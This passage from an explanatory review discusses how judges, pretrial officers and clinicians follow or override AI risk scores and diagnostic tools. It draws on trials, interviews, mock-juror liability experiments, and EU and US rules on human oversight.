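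The share of cases in which physicians would order a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose by 31.6 points for patients who had a collapsed lung and by 5.7 points for those who did not. In the subtle cases, physicians initially answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of these they would order a scan after seeing the software's mark. Among specialists, the 42.6-point increase on subtle cases was also in planned scans, not diagnostic accuracy.

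The software's output was correct for every image, so the study could not measure how many needless scans false alarms would cause. The study's main measure of benefit also could not fall, because it counted a collapsed lung as "captured" if the physician either spotted it at first or would order a scan later. A physician who spotted a collapsed lung and then abandoned that correct answer would still have counted as a success.

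The questions were also confusing. About 30% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other, and none of the options fitted a physician who had decided to order a scan because of the AI. Without the contradictory answers, the overall increase was only 5.1 points. For subtle cases it was still 18.6 points, so the software probably did prompt physicians to check some findings they had missed. A trial in working emergency departments would have to count real scans and record their results.

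### Separating the display from everything else

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in clinics, as they can in courts, because a change that seems due to the software may have other causes. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, a Spanish screening program found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 9.0 with it. The increase of 3.2 was more than twice the difference in the Swedish trial. The Scottish study shows how such a gap could arise without AI. Its human readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women before they saw any AI output, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same center. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the rise could be due to pandemic delays, chance differences in how common cancer was, or extra care by readers who knew about the study.

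Randomization solves that problem, but clinicians still know when they are using AI. They may take more care because researchers are watching, or may write more because software will check their notes. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the patients and the staff who made the follow-up calls did not know who had AI Consult, which makes the results on treatment failure more trustworthy than clinicians' own opinions. In Korom and colleagues' survey, every clinician with the tool who responded said it had improved care.

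None of these deployments gave clinicians the same advice in different forms, so none isolated the effect of the display. Penda's shadow mode came closest, because the same software analyzed both groups' records but showed alerts to only one group. Showing the alerts made little difference in the first month, before the coaching began. But slow responses meant that clinicians did not always see the alerts in time, so this was a poor test of the colors and pop-ups.

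The later randomized trial added no coaching or incentives, and reviewers rated the records more highly when clinicians could see the alerts. Some clinicians in the trial had probably used the tool or received coaching in the first study, which ended only four days before the trial began. If those without access to the alerts had already learned from that experience, the trial would have underestimated the effect. The trial also tested the alerts as a whole, so designers cannot tell whether the pop-up, the color or the written reason mattered most. Penda could test the pop-up separately by showing red alerts as pop-ups to half its clinicians and as optional bells to the other half.

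The wider literature does not settle the choice either. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, selected 45 of the 5,850 studies they screened. They found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, although the results were inconsistent. Explanations can increase trust in both right and wrong advice. Clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI also affected whether they accepted its recommendations, so the same alert may work well in one clinic and fail in another.

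## Why professionals follow or override a tool

Court and hospital records show how often people depart from a tool's recommendations, but seldom why. One judge may override a recommendation because the tool did not account for a relevant fact, and another because the judge worries about press coverage. To find the reasons, researchers have interviewed judges, court staff and clinicians, watched them work, and asked mock jurors whom they would blame when something goes wrong.

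### Judges who use scores selectively

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed lawyers, pretrial staff, and 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban American courts. Esthappan also spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts.

Many of the judges doubted the scores but used them anyway, partly because they lacked time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that a high score made him look for the facts behind it to see whether he agreed. But he found scores most useful when he had not had time to read the file and so could not check them. Judge Williams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling ones unhelpful. That is reasonable, since a score near the average should hardly change a judge's estimate.

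Judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with how the tool measured danger. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She rejected the strict conditions that pretrial staff recommended. At a hearing that Esthappan watched, a public defender argued for release because of a low score, and Garcia interrupted to order detention. The man had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine, and the score did not account for weapons. The allegation about the magazine may be the kind of information, known to the judge but missing from the score, that justifies an override, but the study does not show that such defendants are arrested again more often. Garcia may also have accepted that the man was unlikely to commit a new crime but worried about how much harm one would do.

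Fear of publicity also influenced whether judges followed the tool. Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted citing the score when setting a bond for a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

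Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are good evidence of selective use, but weaker evidence that this selectivity makes decisions harsher. Hall used the score as cover for leniency, as Kentucky judges may have used the state's recommendation in Albright's study. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not measure the effect on who is released.

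Judges were also more skeptical of scores in the county where they hardly knew the officers who prepared them. Their trust may therefore depend on who prepares a report as well as on its format.

### The staff behind the score

Pretrial officers have more influence than a printed score suggests. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's officers interview defendants in jail, enter the answers into a risk tool and send judges a report with the tool's recommendation.

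Some of the answers used to calculate a defendant's score depend on which officer enters them. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer admitted changing answers about employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers if they seemed legitimate. The judge sees only the finished score. A confidence interval around that score would not normally include this uncertainty, because it comes from data entry, not the formula.

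Officers can also override the recommendation openly, with a written explanation to the court. State guidelines say they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Officers can get around the limit by describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances without recording an override. A court that limited judges' overrides might similarly see fewer recorded overrides and more persuasion that goes uncounted.

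Some of the officers' reasons had little to do with the missed court dates and arrests that the tool predicts. One opposed releasing homeless people who used heroin every day, because they might die of an overdose. Another did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offenses because of how it would look. In rape cases, an officer recommended against release so that a judge who released the defendant would have to override the officer, and nobody could blame the agency. After uncomfortable encounters with prosecutors who seemed to hold staff personally responsible, one agency printed a disclaimer on every report stating that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect its staff's opinions.

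Together, the two studies suggest how officers and judges can each leave responsibility to the other. An officer may recommend detention and expect the judge to correct it if necessary, while the judge treats the recommendation as protection against criticism. This is an inference, since Riley's Virginia interviews included only one judge. Printing the tool's original recommendation beside the officer's, with the officer's reason, would at least show the judge which recommendation came from which source. The software could also record changed answers.

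Even a missing score can count against a defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts hold it against defendants if a report says they did not cooperate with the interview. But officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews. People may treat a missing score as evidence, as with the "defers to you" message in the abstention experiment. A report should therefore give the reason for a missing score only if someone has checked that the reason is true.

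### What judges say in surveys

Court records suggest that judges follow pretrial recommendations less often than they report in surveys. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow recommendations they doubt, although the first question was about scores and the second about recommendations. In the RAND study, which used court records, only 22% of judges followed release recommendations more than 70% of the time. The two studies covered different courts and tools, and "often" is vague, but a court that wants to know how often its judges follow a tool should count decisions rather than survey the judges.

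Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, conducted a survey and an experiment with 170 judges, mostly American, recruited through an association of juvenile and family court judges and a general judges' association. About half of the judges thought a tool should carry less weight than clinical opinion, and only 8% thought it should carry more. In their written comments, the most common benefit they cited was having more information, and the most common concern was whether tools are valid. Only 9.2% of the judges invited responded, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

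In the experiment, 139 of the judges read about a teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. The description contained either many risk factors or few, and some judges also read that a tool had rated him high or low risk.

| Recommendation for the high-risk teenager | No tool mentioned | Tool rated him high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home or in custody | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Intensive program | 78.6% | 96.0% |

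The researchers called the difference in placements negligible. The effect on programs looks larger, but the test of whether the tool changed how judges responded to risk fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Judges who saw the rating agreed more with one another about programs, partly because nearly all of them chose an intensive one. The rating also added little information, because it always matched the risk factors the judges had just read. A rating that contradicted the description would be a better test of whether judges follow the tool or their own reading.

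The rating did not make judges think worse of the high-risk teenager, for example by seeing him as a future career criminal. This should somewhat reassure critics who fear that labels create stigma, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### How clinicians use a second opinion

Clinicians can do more with advice than accept or reject it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, where physicians must decide how much fluid to give, whether to use vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. The researchers first observed six hospital teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while treating four difficult cases on screen, three of them with AI. The AI found similar past patients and displayed different facts about them,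 such as their treatments and what happened next.

Simply mentioning an option influenced physicians. In one case, every AI display mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 did. Of the six physicians who had no AI, one considered giving them.

Physicians often adapted the software's plan. When it proposed a second vasopressor for one patient, many agreed that she might need it eventually but wanted to see first how she responded to other treatment. A hospital's log might record this as an override, although the disagreement was mainly about timing. Rejecting advice could also help physicians reason about a case. One physician who disagreed with a suggestion to withhold vasopressors looked for reasons why the patient needed them and identified a possible kidney complication of liver disease.

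Physicians with two plausible plans compared the outcomes of similar patients. One chose diuretics because patients who had received them seemed to do better. That comparison can mislead because doctors may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering.

A warning about fluids made some physicians more willing to give them. The software flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason for caution with fluids, but the case notes said that a recent scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the conflict and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six without AI gave her more than a liter. The flag made physicians check, as Miller hopes evidence will, but nobody knows whether the extra fluid would have helped her.

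Physicians found evidence of what other clinicians had done especially persuasive. In four instances, physicians dropped a plan after seeing that hardly anyone had chosen it for similar patients. In another case, many physicians were deciding between fluids and vasopressors, and all who saw that most clinicians had avoided vasopressors gave fluids. Agreement with peers also reassured physicians who had already decided. But some dismissed the majority's choice. One thought other clinicians had felt they had to act when they could have waited.

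When the software showed that practice was split, or that outcomes did not clearly differ, physicians felt free to choose. Some took this as permission to do what they usually did, and one concluded that any choice would have had much the same result. The display reported a difference only if it was statistically significant, so it did not justify that conclusion. Suppose 50 patients received one treatment and 50 similar patients received another, and 20% of the first group died and 30% of the second. The difference would not be significant, but it could matter a great deal. A screen should distinguish "the treatments work equally well" from "there are too few patients to tell".

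Peer practice is also a poor substitute for evidence that a treatment works. All the past patients came from one medical center, so a consensus among their physicians might reflect local habit. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any display led to better decisions, and only five or six physicians used each display in a given case.

### How far to believe these accounts

People do not always know what influenced them. Many physicians in the sepsis study agreed with the software but denied that it had affected their decision. Some were probably right, since they might have reached the same plan alone, but others may not have noticed the influence. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which misleading advice was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied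 having been misled.

Professionals also have reasons to present themselves well. A judge who tells a researcher that the score is only one factor among many is describing what the law expects. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker, such as Hall's about using the score as a justification or the Virginia officer's about experimenting with the answers, are more believable. They show that these things happen, but accounts from 27 judges or 48 Virginia interviewees cannot show how common they are across the country.

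Interviews are more reliable for finding possible motives than for measuring them. An experiment can then vary one motive at a time, as researchers have begun to do with blame.

### What mock jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

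| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, the radiologist missed the same bleed every time. Jurors apparently treated the AI's correct answer as proof that a careful radiologist would have seen it. That does not follow if the AI also raises many false alarms, because the radiologist must decide without knowing which alarms are real. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is nearly perfect, and says that telling them about its errors made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

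The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). In a new experiment with 282 mock jurors, the AI correctly flagged the brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that it was normal. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after. Reading first may therefore offer legal protection even though trials have not shown that it clearly improves overall accuracy. Jurors may have been rewarding visible effort rather than better care.

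Doctors in other fields face a different question, because the AI recommends a treatment and both choices may be defensible. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults to judge such a case. They also asked German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

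| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

The table compares doctors who gave the same dose, which isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. American adults rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for disagreeing, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians rated the doctor 0.76 points lower for disagreeing when the dose was nonstandard and 0.24 points lower when it was standard, though the 0.24-point difference could be due to chance. So Americans rated even a doctor who gave the standard treatment somewhat lower if the software had advised against it.

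Tacconelli and colleagues instead ask whether a doctor who receives a given recommendation does better to accept or reject it. In the American sample, doctors who rejected standard advice scored 0.71 points lower than those who accepted it, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were "statistically equivalent". They conclude that the law leaves doctors discretion when AI recommends something unusual. But they counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. That is about 0.8 points in the American sample, which is larger than the 0.71-point penalty they treat as important. The results still support their main conclusion that fear of liability need not stop doctors from following AI.

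The average rating was above the midpoint in every group, so participants generally found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. None of these experiments included lawyers, opposing experts or jury deliberation. In a real trial, the defense might tell the jury about the AI's false alarms, which could reduce the penalty for disagreeing.

### How a recorded disagreement can push a doctor to defer

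Disagreeing with an AI tool can harm a doctor in court only if someone can find out about the disagreement. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. Years later, a patient's lawyer could show a jury the AI finding that the radiologist dismissed.

Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and two of the patients have a bleed. If the radiologist overrides all 100 flags, 98 of those decisions are right, but the two mistakes may lead to lawsuits, with the software's correct answer as evidence. If the radiologist orders more tests for everyone, 98 patients have them needlessly and the radiologist faces little legal risk. More tests might still be the right choice, because a missed bleed can be fatal. But the radiologist would have a legal reason to order them even when the benefit to patients did not justify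 them. Grayson Baird, another member of the mock-juror team, warns that patients then go through anxiety, discomfort and follow-up care.

Physicians may fear blame whether they override a tool or follow it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation. One physician also expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the software would be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

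Deleting the records would protect doctors but also hide real negligence and make it impossible to measure reliance on the tool. It would be better to store the tool's output with its error rates, the radiologist's first reading, and a brief reason for the final decision. The juror experiments suggest that recording the error rates and the first reading would make a reasonable disagreement easier to defend. The experiments did not test a written reason, and a poor one could help the patient's lawyer.

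### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets out what a human reviewer of a "high-risk" system must be able to do. These systems include tools that help judges apply the law to the facts and much of the AI in medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and explain how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

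Neither article specifically requires a confidence interval for each case, a second model's answer or a list of contrary evidence. The instructions under Article 13 go to the organization that uses the system, so a hospital could have them on file while its clinicians see only a score. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the application of both articles from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as those used by courts, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

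In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026, developers should describe in plain language the intended patients, the data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. They should also point out when a patient's data are missing or unusual.

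The ability to review a recommendation is a condition for exempting software from regulation as a device, not a right clinicians have with every tool. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify, however clear its explanations are, so the agency regulates it as a device. Clinicians who can review a recommendation may still not do so, especially when a hospital's staff spend about five seconds on each alert.

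States set their own rules for the risk scores used in American courts, which neither regime governs. For example, Wisconsin requires the Loomis warnings, and New Jersey requires judges to explain departures from a recommendation.

### Does human oversight only move the blame?

All these rules assume that reviewers who can overrule the tool will notice when they should. Janhonen and colleagues doubt this for complex software. They argue that if no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the software is making the decision, even if its maker sells it as "support". Responsibility for the result then becomes unclear, because the maker can say that the product only advises and the hospital can point to the clinician who signed.

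If reviewers rarely catch a tool's errors, requiring their approval gives false reassurance and may make a poor tool easier to buy. The experiments and court records support much of this objection. Physicians with AI training still followed advice that contained planted errors, and the Dane County judge made no fewer mistakes after seeing the Public Safety Assessment.

Reviewers sometimes catch errors that nobody else can see. The judge in the Mercedes case found the wrongly counted charge, and an estimated one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the tool. Janhonen and colleagues want clinicians to keep control. They describe a discharge algorithm that could send a patient with serious walking problems home without accounting for the several flights of stairs up to the apartment. A person can also hear a defendant's objections and answer for the decision in public, which matters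 even when it does not make the prediction more accurate.

This reply works only where reviewers have information that the tool lacks, time to consider it and the authority to act on it. The cancer nurse in Sacramento had the information but not the authority. A hospital could test its own arrangements by giving staff realistic practice cases, some with wrong advice, and counting the errors they catch and the good advice they reject. If staff miss most of the errors, it is hard to justify blaming only the person who signed. Radiologists are divided over who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful result and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.
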